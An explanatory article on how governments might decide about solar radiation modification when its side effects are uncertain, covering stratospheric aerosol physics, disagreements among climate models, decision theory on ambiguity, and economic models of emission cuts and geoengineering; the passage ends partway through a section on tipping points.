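# Deciding on Solar Radiation Modification When Its Side Effects Are Poorly Understood

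## Solar radiation modification and the kinds of uncertainty about it

Solar radiation modification (SRM), also called solar geoengineering or solar radiation management, is the deliberate reflection of sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), would put tiny reflecting particles, usually sulphate, into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and about 20 km up in the tropics. Climate scientists are fairly confident that SAI would lower the Earth's average temperature, but much less confident about its side effects, which include changes in rainfall and in the ozone layer. Economists and decision theorists have therefore asked how governments should choose whether to use SRM, and how much of it, when experts cannot agree on the probability of harm.

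### How stratospheric aerosol injection cools

The Earth's temperature depends on the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the infrared radiation it sends back to space. Clouds, particles, air and the ground reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight. Greenhouse gases hold back some of the outgoing infrared radiation. The carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times holds back about 2.3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing for policymakers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs by slightly increasing the share it reflects.

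In the usual proposal, high-flying aircraft release sulphur dioxide gas. Over about a month the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which condenses into fine droplets that scatter sunlight. Winds spread the droplets across a hemisphere within a few months. The main reason for releasing the gas so high is that the droplets stay aloft for one to two years, whereas particles in the lower atmosphere last only days or weeks. The aircraft would still have to keep flying for as long as anyone wanted the cooling.

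The effects of injection depend on its location as well as its amount. In climate models, injecting only at the equator would reduce rainfall there and cool the latitudes unevenly, while injecting in one hemisphere could shift tropical rain belts. Injecting at several latitudes, for example 30° north and 30° south, cools the planet more evenly.

Part of the evidence comes from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by mid-1992 the global average temperature had fallen by 0.3 to 0.5°C. Sulphur makes up half the mass of the gas, so the eruption delivered roughly 5 to 7.5 TgS (million tonnes of sulphur, the usual unit for yearly injection). The summary edition of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* estimates that a lasting cooling of about 1°C would take roughly one Pinatubo's worth of sulphur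 dioxide every year, though recent estimates of the amount differ more than twofold.

Yearly injections the size of Pinatubo's would cool the planet more than the single eruption did because the oceans respond slowly. In climate models, about half of the full temperature response to a lasting change occurs within ten years, and Pinatubo's droplets were gone long before that. However, under continuous injection the droplets grow larger, and larger droplets scatter less light and fall out sooner, so each extra tonne produces less cooling. Simulations suggest that this loss becomes important above 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

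These differences limit what scientists can learn about SAI from an eruption. A brief pulse of particles cools the land much faster than the sea, and it gives little or no information about how decades of SAI would affect slow swings in the climate such as El Niño. The Royal Society concludes that scientists cannot infer the response to SAI directly from the response to a volcano. Eruptions are more useful for testing climate models. If a model reproduces what happened after Pinatubo, its simulation of the particles deserves more trust.

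### Fast, cheap and imperfect

The economists Zeckhauser and Wagner describe SRM as "fast, cheap, and imperfect" in *The Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*. Its speed is largely undisputed. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of climate intervention, also says SAI would start to lower temperatures within months. Emission cuts take decades to show in the temperature record.

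"Cheap" refers to the direct cost of putting the particles into the stratosphere. Recent estimates are a few tens of billions of US dollars a year for each degree of cooling, including development. The operation would still be large. One estimate is that 1°C of cooling would require about 1,800 flights a day carrying 15 tonnes each, or almost 10 million tonnes a year. London Heathrow handles around 650 take-offs a day. Existing large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles do not last as long. The low cost has led to worries that a single country or a rich individual might act alone, but the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. The cost estimates also exclude any damage from side effects, and the amount of that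 damage is disputed.

The first flaw of SRM is that it leaves the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans would go on acidifying. Global rainfall would also drop more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling. About a fifth of a pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after a thousand years, while the droplets are gone in a year or two, so anyone who starts SRM to mask a large warming takes on a long commitment. If the flights stopped suddenly, the masked warming would return, probably more than half of it within the first decade. This rapid rebound is called termination shock, and ecosystems that adapt slowly would suffer most from it.

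By late 2026 interest in SRM had spread somewhat beyond academia. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling. The Natural Environment Research Council has added £10 million for modelling, and the Quadrature Climate Foundation, a London philanthropy, planned to spend $40 million over three years. Fewer private firms are involved, and their prospects vary. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the start-up wants governments as customers. Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", has 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). The US National Academies (2021), the UN Environment Programme (2023) and the European Commission's scientific advisers (2024) all published assessments before the Royal Society did. There is still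 no agreement on who would decide about deployment, as ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges, and the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on SRM and adopted neither. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. The field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

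### The choice

A government considering SRM must decide how far to cut emissions and how much sulphur, if any, to inject each year. With deep cuts and removal of carbon dioxide from the air, SRM could lower the peak of a temporary overshoot of a temperature target and then be phased out, although even that might take more than a century. With weak cuts, holding the same target would require ever larger injections. A third option is to offset only part of the warming, without aiming for a particular temperature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the Royal Society both hold that SRM could at best supplement emission cuts.

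Injecting nothing is also an option, and its consequences are uncertain too. Current policies point to a peak warming this century of about 3.1°C. The actual figure depends on future emissions and on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, with a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C. The effects of a given amount of warming on harvests, coasts and migration are even less certain. The Royal Society accepts that policymakers may one day judge SRM "the less bad of two bad options", but says the relative risks are currently very hard to quantify.

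### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

"Uncertain" covers several different conditions, and decision theorists have kept them apart since the economist Frank Knight wrote about them in 1921.

Under *risk*, the decision-maker knows the probability of every outcome. For example, the chance of rolling a seven with two dice is one in six. Clear examples from SRM are hard to find, and Zeckhauser and Wagner say that virtually nothing about climate change involves mere risk. The closest example is running a single climate model many times with the same injection and slightly different starting weather. If 30 out of 100 runs gave some region an unusually dry decade, the chance of a dry decade there would be about 30%, assuming the model is correct.

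Few people are prepared to do that, so the problem becomes one of *ambiguity*, in which the chooser can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities. (This is also called Knightian uncertainty or deep uncertainty, and Zeckhauser and Wagner call it "uncertainty".) Under SAI, rainfall in a given region could increase, decrease or stay about the same. For some regions, climate models disagree even on the direction of the change, so there is no agreed probability of a failed monsoon.

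Climate sensitivity, which helps determine how much cooling a given amount of reflected sunlight would bring, is an example of why more computing does not easily turn ambiguity into risk. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, set out some twenty published probability distributions for it. The distributions make a value below 1°C very unlikely, and most place much of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C, but they disagree about the chance of very high values, which would cause the worst damage. Any set of weights used to average them is partly a matter of judgement, because the studies are not independent estimates and nobody can say exactly how they depend on one another. The underlying models share many features, and their builders calibrate them on related data. Researchers also cannot run a warming experiment on a duplicate Earth to find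 out which model is best.

*Ignorance* is worse, because the list of possible outcomes is missing an important one. Zeckhauser and Wagner take their SRM example from the eruption of Pinatubo. In 2018, researchers studying how volcanic particles affect crops found that the harm from altered sunlight had roughly cancelled the benefit from lower heat stress, leaving no significant effect on global yields. They extended the result to SRM. Whether or not that extension is sound, they published it more than 25 years after the eruption. Heal and Millner give a similar example from ordinary climate change, the possible disruption of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which scientists did not recognise as a danger until the 1990s. Examples of ignorance can only be given in hindsight, because an effect that someone can name is already a case of ambiguity.

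### Expected utility and Ellsberg's urns

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximize expected utility. For an action *a* and possible states of the world *s*,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability of state *s*, u(a, s) is the value (the "utility") of what happens if one takes action *a* in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. Dislike of risk enters through the shape of *u*. If each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before, a sure middling income beats an even gamble between a high one and a low one.

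Suppose, to illustrate the rule with invented numbers, that SRM has a utility of 80 if its side effects are mild and 0 if they are severe, and that doing without it has a utility of 40 either way. If *p* is the probability of mild side effects, SRM has an expected utility of 80*p*, so it is the better choice under the rule whenever *p* is above one half. Its expected utility is 56 at *p* = 0.7 and 24 at *p* = 0.3. If an adviser can say only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the rule cannot determine which option is better.

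In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if she had a single set of probabilities and maximized expected utility with them. These probabilities are subjective, so it does not matter that data cannot determine them. On this view, the adviser should use the probability she finds most credible, and ambiguity needs no separate treatment.

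Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued against this conclusion with a pair of bets. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms. In the simplest, there are two urns with 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second holds red and black balls in a proportion you are not told. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on, and nothing otherwise.

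Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when they bet on red, and most of them prefer it again when they bet on black. Each choice looks sensible by itself, but no set of probabilities is consistent with both. Let *q* be the probability that a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn, and let the utility of $100 be 1 and the utility of nothing be 0.

- Preferring the known urn for red means that 0.5 > q.
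- Preferring the known urn for black means that 0.5 > 1 − q, and so q > 0.5.

No probability can be both below and above one half. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same two prizes, so changing the shape of the utility function does not change how the bets rank. These people dislike not knowing the odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg described them as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without really expecting the worst.

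When Ellsberg put his bets to leading theorists of the day, some of them, including Savage, made these choices and kept to them after reflecting on the conflict with the axioms. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which also breaks the axioms, and Ellsberg thought them just as reasonable. Heal and Millner cite an adaptation of the experiment in which some climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity did not fit any single set of subjective probabilities. Theorists still disagree on the separate question of whether a government should be averse to ambiguity, and they have devised several formal rules for those who think it should.

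Ellsberg's gambler can always choose the urn with 50 red balls, whose odds are known. A government deciding on SRM has no such option, because if it injects no sulphur, it still faces warming whose size and damage are ambiguous. Disliking unknown odds is therefore not enough for it to decide which option to avoid.

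## What is not known about the cooling and its side effects

After sulphur dioxide is released, it has to form droplets of a suitable size, and the droplets have to reflect enough sunlight to cool the surface. The droplets and the cooling would then alter ozone, rainfall, ocean currents, crops and health. Nobody has observed this process under continuous injection. Most of the evidence comes from Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and the models' results differ at every step.

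In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), modelling groups run the same experiment on different models and compare the results. An older experiment, G6sulfur, simulated enough injection near the equator to lower temperatures in a high-emissions future to those of a medium-emissions one. Its successor, G6-1.5K-SAI, starts from a medium-emissions future. The models simulate injecting equal amounts at 30° north and 30° south from 2035 to 2084 to hold the global temperature at its 2020–2039 average, a stand-in for 1.5°C of warming. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results, from four models.

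### Droplet size

Sulphate droplets scatter sunlight best at a radius of about 0.3 micrometres. Under continuous injection, some of the new sulphuric acid forms small droplets and the rest condenses on existing ones, making them bigger. The balance between the two largely determines how well the droplet layer reflects sunlight and how long it lasts. In the four G6-1.5K-SAI models, the average lifetime of the injected sulphur ranges from about 8 to 17 months.

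No global model can follow every droplet, so modellers simplify in one of two ways. A *modal* scheme assumes droplet sizes follow a few bell-shaped curves of fixed width. A *sectional* scheme sorts the droplets into many size bins and tracks each bin. In *Uncertainties of SAI efficiency and impacts*, Tilmes, Visioni and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters by running one climate model with each kind of scheme and changing nothing else.

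For the same injection of sulphur dioxide, the modal scheme kept almost twice as much sulphate in the stratosphere as the sectional scheme. It uses a narrow size distribution for the largest droplets, which stops them from growing very big, so fewer fall out. Injecting at two points left more sulphate aloft than spreading the same amount across the tropics and subtropics in the sectional scheme, but less in the modal scheme, so a planner trying to keep the most sulphate aloft would choose a different pattern depending on the scheme.

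Tilmes and colleagues trust the sectional scheme more because it better reproduced the droplet sizes after the Pinatubo eruption. But its largest bin ends at 1.3 micrometres, and at 25 TgS a year the sulphate accumulates in that bin, so this scheme too may understate how fast big droplets fall.

Greater detail does not always lower the estimate of cooling. An earlier comparison by Laakso and others (2022) found more cooling power with a detailed sectional scheme than with a modal one, because their modal scheme had a gap at the particle sizes that scatter light best. Yu, Luo and Nair (2026), in *Higher efficacy of SO2 and accumulation mode-H2SO4 stratospheric aerosol injection*, put another sectional scheme into two global models and got results near the top of the published range. Modellers therefore have no simple correction to apply to the older, coarser results.

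### Cooling efficacy

Cooling efficacy is the cooling obtained per unit of material injected. The G6-1.5K-SAI results appear to constrain it well. The table gives averages for 2065–2084, with injection amounts converted to the equivalent mass of sulphur.

| Model | Cooling (°C) | Injection (TgS a year) | Cooling per TgS a year (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESM (US) | 1.28 | 5.8 | 0.22 |
| E3SM (US) | 1.49 | 7.5 | 0.20 |
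| MIROC (Japan) | 1.07 | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| UKESM (UK) | 1.88 | 7.2 | 0.26 |

The injections differ widely, mainly because the models warm at different rates and so have different amounts of warming to offset. The last column varies much less. However, Lee and colleagues warn that this agreement may not mean the figure is accurate, and their reason becomes clear when efficacy is split into two factors:

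cooling per TgS = (optical depth per TgS) × (cooling per unit of optical depth)

Optical depth measures how strongly the droplet layer blocks the direct beam of sunlight. CESM and UKESM produce a lot of optical depth per tonne but little cooling per unit of optical depth, while E3SM and MIROC do the reverse. These differences roughly cancel, so the four models produce similar cooling per tonne. If one group corrected only one of the two factors, its model's estimate of cooling per tonne would move away from the others.

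Wider comparisons show less agreement. Earlier multi-model results, which Tilmes and colleagues summarise, ranged from about 0.08 to 0.26°C per TgS, so all four values in the table lie in the upper part of that range. Across 14 models, Yu and colleagues found that the change in the Earth's energy balance per tonne of sulphur differed by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. In the two-scheme test, the amount of sulphur dioxide needed for the same change in the energy balance also differed severalfold at high injection rates. (Tilmes and colleagues give the factor as 2.5 in one place and 5 in another.)

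### Ozone

Droplets affect ozone in three ways. In the lower stratosphere, reactions on their surfaces release active chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone. Higher up, the same surfaces remove reactive nitrogen, which slows a different ozone-destroying cycle. The droplets also absorb infrared radiation and warm the air around them, which changes the winds that carry ozone from the tropics towards the poles.

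The balance between these effects depends on where the aircraft release the gas. *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection* (Bednarz, Butler and colleagues, 2026) found that global ozone fell by 1 to 2% in all three of the G6-1.5K-SAI models it analysed. In one model with injection at the equator, however, global ozone rose by 5.5 Dobson units for each degree of cooling. (A Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at ground-level pressure, and the global average is about 300 units.) The loss per degree of cooling also depends on the date. It is about twice as large in 2045–2064 as in 2065–2084, because the chlorine and bromine from banned chemicals are slowly disappearing.

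Estimates of springtime ozone loss over Antarctica, where the ozone hole forms, differ more between models than between injection latitudes. The loss per degree of cooling in 2045–2064 is 13 Dobson units in UKESM, 22 in MIROC and 44 in CESM. *Injection near the stratopause mitigates the stratospheric side effects of sulfur-based climate intervention* (2025) estimates that releasing 5 TgS a year at 25 km could delay the recovery of October ozone over Antarctica to its 1980s level by 25 to 55 years.

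Part of the disagreement between models comes from how much the droplets heat the stratosphere. Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026), in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario*, gave five models an identical droplet layer, so droplet growth could not differ between them. The warming of the tropical lower stratosphere still differed by up to 4°C. Bednarz and colleagues found that the winds around the pole strengthen more in models with more tropical heating, and that Antarctic ozone loss closely follows this strengthening. This relationship could help narrow the range across models, although the correlation rests on only six points (three models in two periods).

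Modellers have also had to withdraw a conclusion about ozone. *Stratospheric ozone response to sulfate aerosol and solar dimming climate interventions* (Tilmes, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) concluded from the G6sulfur runs that SAI would increase winter ozone over the northern mid-latitudes. In the newer experiment, only CESM clearly shows this increase. The injection latitude had changed, but the earlier UKESM runs also had a bug that left out the ozone-destroying reactions on the injected droplets. Bednarz and colleagues reran UKESM with those reactions included.

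### Rainfall, ocean circulation, crops and health

Sunlight supplies much of the energy for evaporation, so reflecting some of it reduces global rainfall. In the G6-1.5K-SAI runs, warming adds 0.09 mm of rain a day to the global average and SAI removes 0.11 mm, for a net loss of 0.02 mm. In G6sulfur, the same 1.4°C of cooling leaves a net loss of 0.09 mm. Lee and colleagues caution that the two experiments differ in their emissions as well as their injection latitudes, so better placement of the injections does not explain all of the difference. All the models in both experiments show a global decrease, so its direction is one of the firmer results. Regional changes are not visible in the global average, and the four newer models disagree on their pattern in the tropics.

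Less is known about the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and which greenhouse warming could weaken. In a separate 2025 paper, Bednarz and others concluded that cooling the planet might protect the circulation, but that this depends critically on the injection location. Model results also differ on what SAI would have to prevent. Without injection, CESM and MIROC show a patch of cooling in the Labrador Sea that suggests a slowing circulation, but the other two models do not. The Royal Society lists ocean circulation among the wider effects that remain uncertain.

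For crops, the uncertainties about heat, rain and light combine. SAI would reduce heat stress while leaving carbon dioxide high, which helps many plants grow. It would also dim direct sunlight and make more of the remaining light diffuse, and diffuse light reaches shaded leaves better. Haywood, Boucher and colleagues (2025) say in *World Climate Research Programme lighthouse activity*, a review of research gaps, that the resulting gain in plant growth might level off or even reverse with more SRM. The Pinatubo study of crop yields cannot show whether this would happen, because it concerned a brief pulse of particles.

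Ozone loss affects health by letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer but also helps the body make vitamin D. Bednarz and colleagues point out that without SAI, ozone would probably rise above its historical level later this century, and that researchers do not yet understand the health effects of that rise well. They therefore reject the common assumption that any ozone loss from SAI would be purely harmful. They also expect the loss to be smaller than the worst loss that the banned chemicals caused.

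### From side effects to a share of world output

An economist who wants to compare SRM with other policies needs all of this in money. The usual shortcut is a single number, *d*, the share of world output lost for each TgS injected per year. For small losses,

share of output lost to side effects ≈ d × S

where *S* is the yearly injection in TgS. Meier and Traeger (2023), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, converted the assumptions in three earlier economic studies into values of *d*: Goes and colleagues (2011), Emmerling and Tavoni (2018), and Heutel and colleagues (2018).

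| Study | Assumed loss | *d*, share of world output lost per TgS |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and colleagues | 0 to 5% of output for offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide | 0 to 0.17% |
| Emmerling and Tavoni | 3% of consumption for each 3.5 watts per square metre offset | 0.1% |
| Heutel and colleagues | 3% of output for offsetting all the change in the energy balance since pre-industrial times | 0.21% |

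World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a *d* of 0.1% means that side effects cost more than $100 billion for each TgS. At the efficacy in the G6-1.5K-SAI runs, 1°C of cooling takes about 4.5 TgS a year. The side effects would then cost over $450 billion a year, compared with a few tens of billions for the flights, so whether SRM looks cheap depends almost entirely on *d*.

The three values of *d* are assumptions. Meier and Traeger say that the empirical basis for them is limited or hardly exists, because there is nothing comparable to measure apart from a few volcanic eruptions. The values are roughly similar, but this is weak support because nobody derived them from separate measurements of damage. Some economists, including Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2013), show how the best policy changes with *d* instead of choosing a value.

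Converting these losses to a loss per teragram of sulphur requires an assumption about cooling efficacy, because all three studies tied the loss to the amount of warming offset. The 0.17% figure for Goes and colleagues assumes that offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide takes about 29 TgS a year (5% divided by 0.17%). If the droplets reflected only half as much sunlight per tonne, it would take 58 TgS a year, and the same 5% loss would give a *d* of about 0.09%. Lowering *d* in this way makes sense for harm caused by the dimming, such as reduced rainfall, but less sense for ozone loss, which depends on the droplets themselves and could grow with every extra tonne. Nobody knows which kind of harm would be greater.

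A constant *d* also gives every tonne the same weight, regardless of when or at what latitude it is injected. But in the ozone results, the same amount of cooling destroys about half as much ozone later in the century, and may add ozone if the injection is at the equator. Haywood and colleagues list further costs that economists have struggled to include, such as monitoring, the risk of failure and compensation for countries that lose out.

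### Why the spread of models is not a probability distribution

Fitting a bell curve to the model results could understate the uncertainty in cooling efficacy. The four G6-1.5K-SAI models average about 0.22°C of cooling per TgS, with a standard deviation of about 0.02°C, so the curve would put the true value between 0.18 and 0.26°C with 95% probability. But CESM, one of the four models, uses a modal aerosol scheme. When Tilmes and colleagues tested a sectional scheme, it reduced the effect on the energy balance by up to half, with larger reductions at high injection rates. If the cooling also fell by half, changing this one component would lower CESM's value to about 0.11°C, which the fitted curve would treat as practically impossible.

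The problem is errors that the models have in common. Write the result of model *i* as

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

where θ is the true value, *b* is an error common to all the models and eᵢ is the model's own error. The difference between any two models is eᵢ − eⱼ, so the spread contains no information about *b*. Averaging more models shrinks the individual errors but leaves *b* untouched. A large *b* with small individual errors would look like a confident consensus.

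There are good reasons to suspect that the models share an error. Lee and colleagues note that all four use modal schemes, and that CESM and E3SM use versions of the same code. Developers have also checked or adjusted all four schemes against the Pinatubo eruption. Matching an eruption is a sensible test, but similar schemes can all pass it and still give similar wrong answers for decades of continuous injection. The schemes may also all omit the same process. For example, global models poorly represent how the narrow plume behind an aircraft mixes into the surrounding air, and droplets begin to form and collide in that plume.

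The spread also depends on which modelling groups take part. In G6sulfur it was wider largely because two versions of one German model, at low and high resolution, produced unusually little cooling per tonne. It would be a mistake to count them as independent results, or to drop them just because they disagree with the others. According to Reflective's research roadmap *Expand GeoMIP*, only seven Earth system models take part in GeoMIP, compared with more than 100 in the main international comparison of climate models. With so few, researchers cannot reliably tell real physical uncertainty from the quirks of particular models.

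The spread among model results can be wider than the real uncertainty, as well as narrower. The UKESM runs that left out ozone reactions on the injected droplets increased the apparent disagreement about ozone, but they gave no reason to doubt that those reactions happen. A set of model results is best read as a list of possibilities that nobody has ruled out, so the planner still faces ambiguity.

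### What research could settle before deployment

Some of these gaps are ordinary scientific problems. Groups could run G6-1.5K-SAI with sectional schemes, improve how modal schemes simulate the formation of new droplets, and investigate why the same droplet layer heats the stratosphere by different amounts. Eastham and others (2025), whom Lee and colleagues cite, recommend laboratory work and small outdoor experiments to study droplet growth and plumes. Such work could narrow the ranges for cooling efficacy and the chemical part of ozone loss without changing the climate.

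No natural event has been large and long enough to show how rainfall, ocean currents and harvests respond to decades of reflected sunlight. Meier and Traeger think it unlikely that anyone can greatly reduce the uncertainty about side effects before testing stratospheric aerosol injection on a large scale. They expect a decade of large-scale use to reveal much about how well it cools and something about the damage it does, but to leave its long-term and cumulative effects uncertain.

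Satellites could measure the reflected sunlight fairly soon, but the Royal Society says that confidently detecting the effect on surface temperature might take decades, because the climate naturally varies so much, especially within regions. SAPEA (2024), a group of European academies that reviewed the evidence for the European Commission, reports that its own experts disagree about whether even a risky planet-scale experiment could produce the evidence policymakers need. Damage to crops or health would be harder to trace than a change in temperature, because farming and medicine would also change over the same decades.

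## Deployment when probabilities are taken as known

The simplest way to judge SRM is to give each unknown quantity a probability distribution and find the policy with the lowest expected cost. Economists who do this know the distributions are rough, but use them to learn how the choice of policy depends on the order of decisions, the shape of the damage function and the chance that SRM will one day stop. Models of ambiguity start from the same calculations but replace the single distribution with several.

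### Emission cuts first, SRM later

Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2012; in print 2013), in *Climate policy under uncertainty*, reduced the problem to two decisions. A single planner for the whole world first decides how far to cut emissions, without knowing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The planner then learns the response and decides how much SRM to use. The decisions come in this order because SRM acts fast enough to start after the planner learns that the response is strong, while emission cuts started then would come too late.

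The warming that remains after both decisions is

ΔT = λ × (R(A) − G)

Here λ is the warming caused by each extra watt per square metre, R(A) is the energy that carbon dioxide holds back after emission cuts of size *A*, and *G* is the part of it that SRM offsets. With concentrations in parts per million, R(A) = 5.35 × ln((685 − A) / 270), where 685 is the concentration in 2100 without any cuts and 270 is the pre-industrial level. The planner minimizes the expected value of

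total cost = k₁A^2.8 + k₂G + c₁(685 − A)² + c₂ΔT² + c₃G²

The first two terms are the costs of cutting emissions and of carrying out SRM. The third is the harm that carbon dioxide does regardless of temperature, mainly by acidifying the oceans. The last two are the damage from warming and from the side effects of SRM.

Most of the numbers come from DICE, an integrated assessment model by the economist William Nordhaus. With no action, warming averages 4.28°C in 2100 and costs 3% of world output, and acidification adds a tenth as much. Lowering the temperature by 1°C through emission cuts costs 1% of output, and SRM costs a hundredth as much as emission cuts. The climate response parameter λ has a 90% chance of being 0.7 and a 10% chance of being 2.3, which correspond to climate sensitivities of 2.6°C and 8.5°C. Moreno-Cruz and Keith saw no reliable basis for *c₃*, so they varied it from zero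 to a level at which offsetting all the warming would do 1.5 times as much harm as the warming.

The way to solve such a problem is to start from the second decision. By then the planner knows λ and can no longer change *A*. Let *W* be the loss from warming without SRM, and *B* the loss from side effects if SRM offset all of the warming. Ignoring the small direct cost, the best share of the warming to offset is W / (W + B), and the loss that remains is

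W × B / (W + B)

This is always smaller than both *W* and *B*, so SRM limits the loss to less than *B* however bad the warming turns out to be. The table shows the case where *B* is 3% of output, which is as harmful as average warming. It leaves out emission cuts and acidification.

| | Likely case (90%) | Unlucky case (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 2.6°C | 8.5°C |
| Warming without action | 3.5°C | 11.5°C |
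| Loss from warming without SRM | 2.0% of output | 21.5% of output |
| Share of warming offset by SRM | 40% | 88% |
| Loss that remains | 1.2% of output | 2.6% of output |

This is why Moreno-Cruz and Keith call SRM insurance. The planner uses a moderate amount in the likely case and a lot in the unlucky one, where SRM prevents much more damage than its side effects cause. In their full solution, which includes emission cuts, SRM lowers the expected cost of climate change by about 85% if it has no side effects and by about half if its side effects are as harmful as climate change. They conclude that SRM is valuable mainly for its speed and less for its low price.

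The arithmetic supports the insurance argument, but with a smaller role for speed. If the planner had to choose the amount of SRM before learning λ, the expected loss in the simplified case above would fall from 3.9% of output to 1.7%, compared with 1.3% for a planner who learns λ first. Most of the gain therefore comes from the assumption that side effects grow with the square of *G*, which makes small amounts of SRM almost harmless. Moreno-Cruz and Keith say in a footnote that there is no evidence on how steeply these damages rise.

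They then made the side effects uncertain too, with a 50% chance that *B* is zero and a 50% chance that it equals the damage from climate change. Research can shift these odds in either direction before the planner acts. They found that even modest reductions in this uncertainty can lower the total cost of climate change by about 10%. The saving is larger if the research comes before the decision on emissions as well as the one on SRM.

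The 10% is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it depends heavily on how much researchers learn. A rough calculation with the same numbers, again without emission cuts, gives a saving of about 4% if research moves the odds from 50:50 to 75:25, and about 20% if it removes the uncertainty entirely. Still, Moreno-Cruz and Keith point out that a 5% saving would be worth 0.05% of world output a year, while the world was then spending less than $10 million a year on SRM research. They add that nobody knows how much uncertainty a given amount of spending would remove.

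### Two uncertainties, two effects

A model with only two decisions cannot show when SRM should start or how it would change the price of carbon. Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh (2017), in *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon*, therefore added SRM to DICE itself, which follows the economy and the climate over centuries. With SRM available, the best policy cuts emissions by up to eight percentage points less, and its carbon price is up to 15% lower. The price falls because a tonne of carbon dioxide does less damage when SRM can offset some of its warming. It stays above zero because carbon dioxide also does harm that SRM cannot prevent.

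These figures are sensitive to the details of the model. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh (2015) estimated that emission cuts would be up to 25 percentage points smaller and the carbon price 30 to 45% lower. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions, but a government could not base a carbon tax on its size.

In the published version, uncertainty about climate sensitivity leads to more SRM and larger emission cuts, while uncertainty about the damage from SRM leads to less SRM. The first result arises because damage rises with the square of the warming. In Moreno-Cruz and Keith's numbers, the average λ is 0.86, which squared is 0.74, but the average of λ² is 0.97 because squaring gives more weight to high values. Uncertainty alone therefore raises the expected loss from warming by about 30%, so the best policy uses more SRM and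 cuts emissions further.

For side effects, by contrast, only the average of *c₃* matters to a planner who must choose without learning more, provided the planner is risk-neutral and the loss is proportional to *c₃*, as in Moreno-Cruz and Keith's model. The spread of *c₃* reduces SRM only under further assumptions. In the theoretical part of the working paper, Heutel and colleagues assume that more uncertainty about SRM lowers its expected marginal benefit, either because of the shape of the damage function or because people dislike risk.

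In the working paper's simulations, by contrast, uncertainty about side effects raised the average use of SRM. Heutel and colleagues explain that the planner uses far more SRM when the damage turns out to be low. The formula for the best share to offset shows how this can happen. In the likely case for climate sensitivity, a planner who acts on an average *B* of 1.5% offsets 57% of the warming. A planner who first finds out whether *B* is zero or 3% offsets either 100% or 40%, an average of 70%. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on whether the planner learns *B* before acting.

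In the working paper, the peak amount of SRM ranged from 10% to 150% of what would offset all the warming effect of the carbon dioxide, depending on the damage from SRM, while the best path for emission cuts hardly changed. A planner could therefore have a fairly good idea of how fast to cut emissions but almost no idea of how much SRM to use.

### Tipping points

The analysis so far has assumed that damage rises smoothly with temperature. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes in a way that is hard to reverse. Because SRM can keep the temperature below such a threshold, tipping points might strengthen the case for using it early. *Climate Tipping Points and Solar Geoengineering* (Heutel and colleagues, 2016) compares three rules: banning SRM, using it as insurance against tipping, and using it only as a remedy after tipping.

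Helwegen, Wieners and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing CO2 emission reduction by solar radiation management*, argued that Heutel and colleagues' method of solving their models, which looks only four steps ahead, does not work for decisions whose effects last centuries. They instead used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final date so that each decision takes account of all the later ones. In their version of DICE, tipping is impossible below 2°C of warming and becomes more likely with each further degree. Tipping permanently removes 10% of world output. SRM also has a 20% chance of failing over 400 years, and after a failure nobody can use it again.

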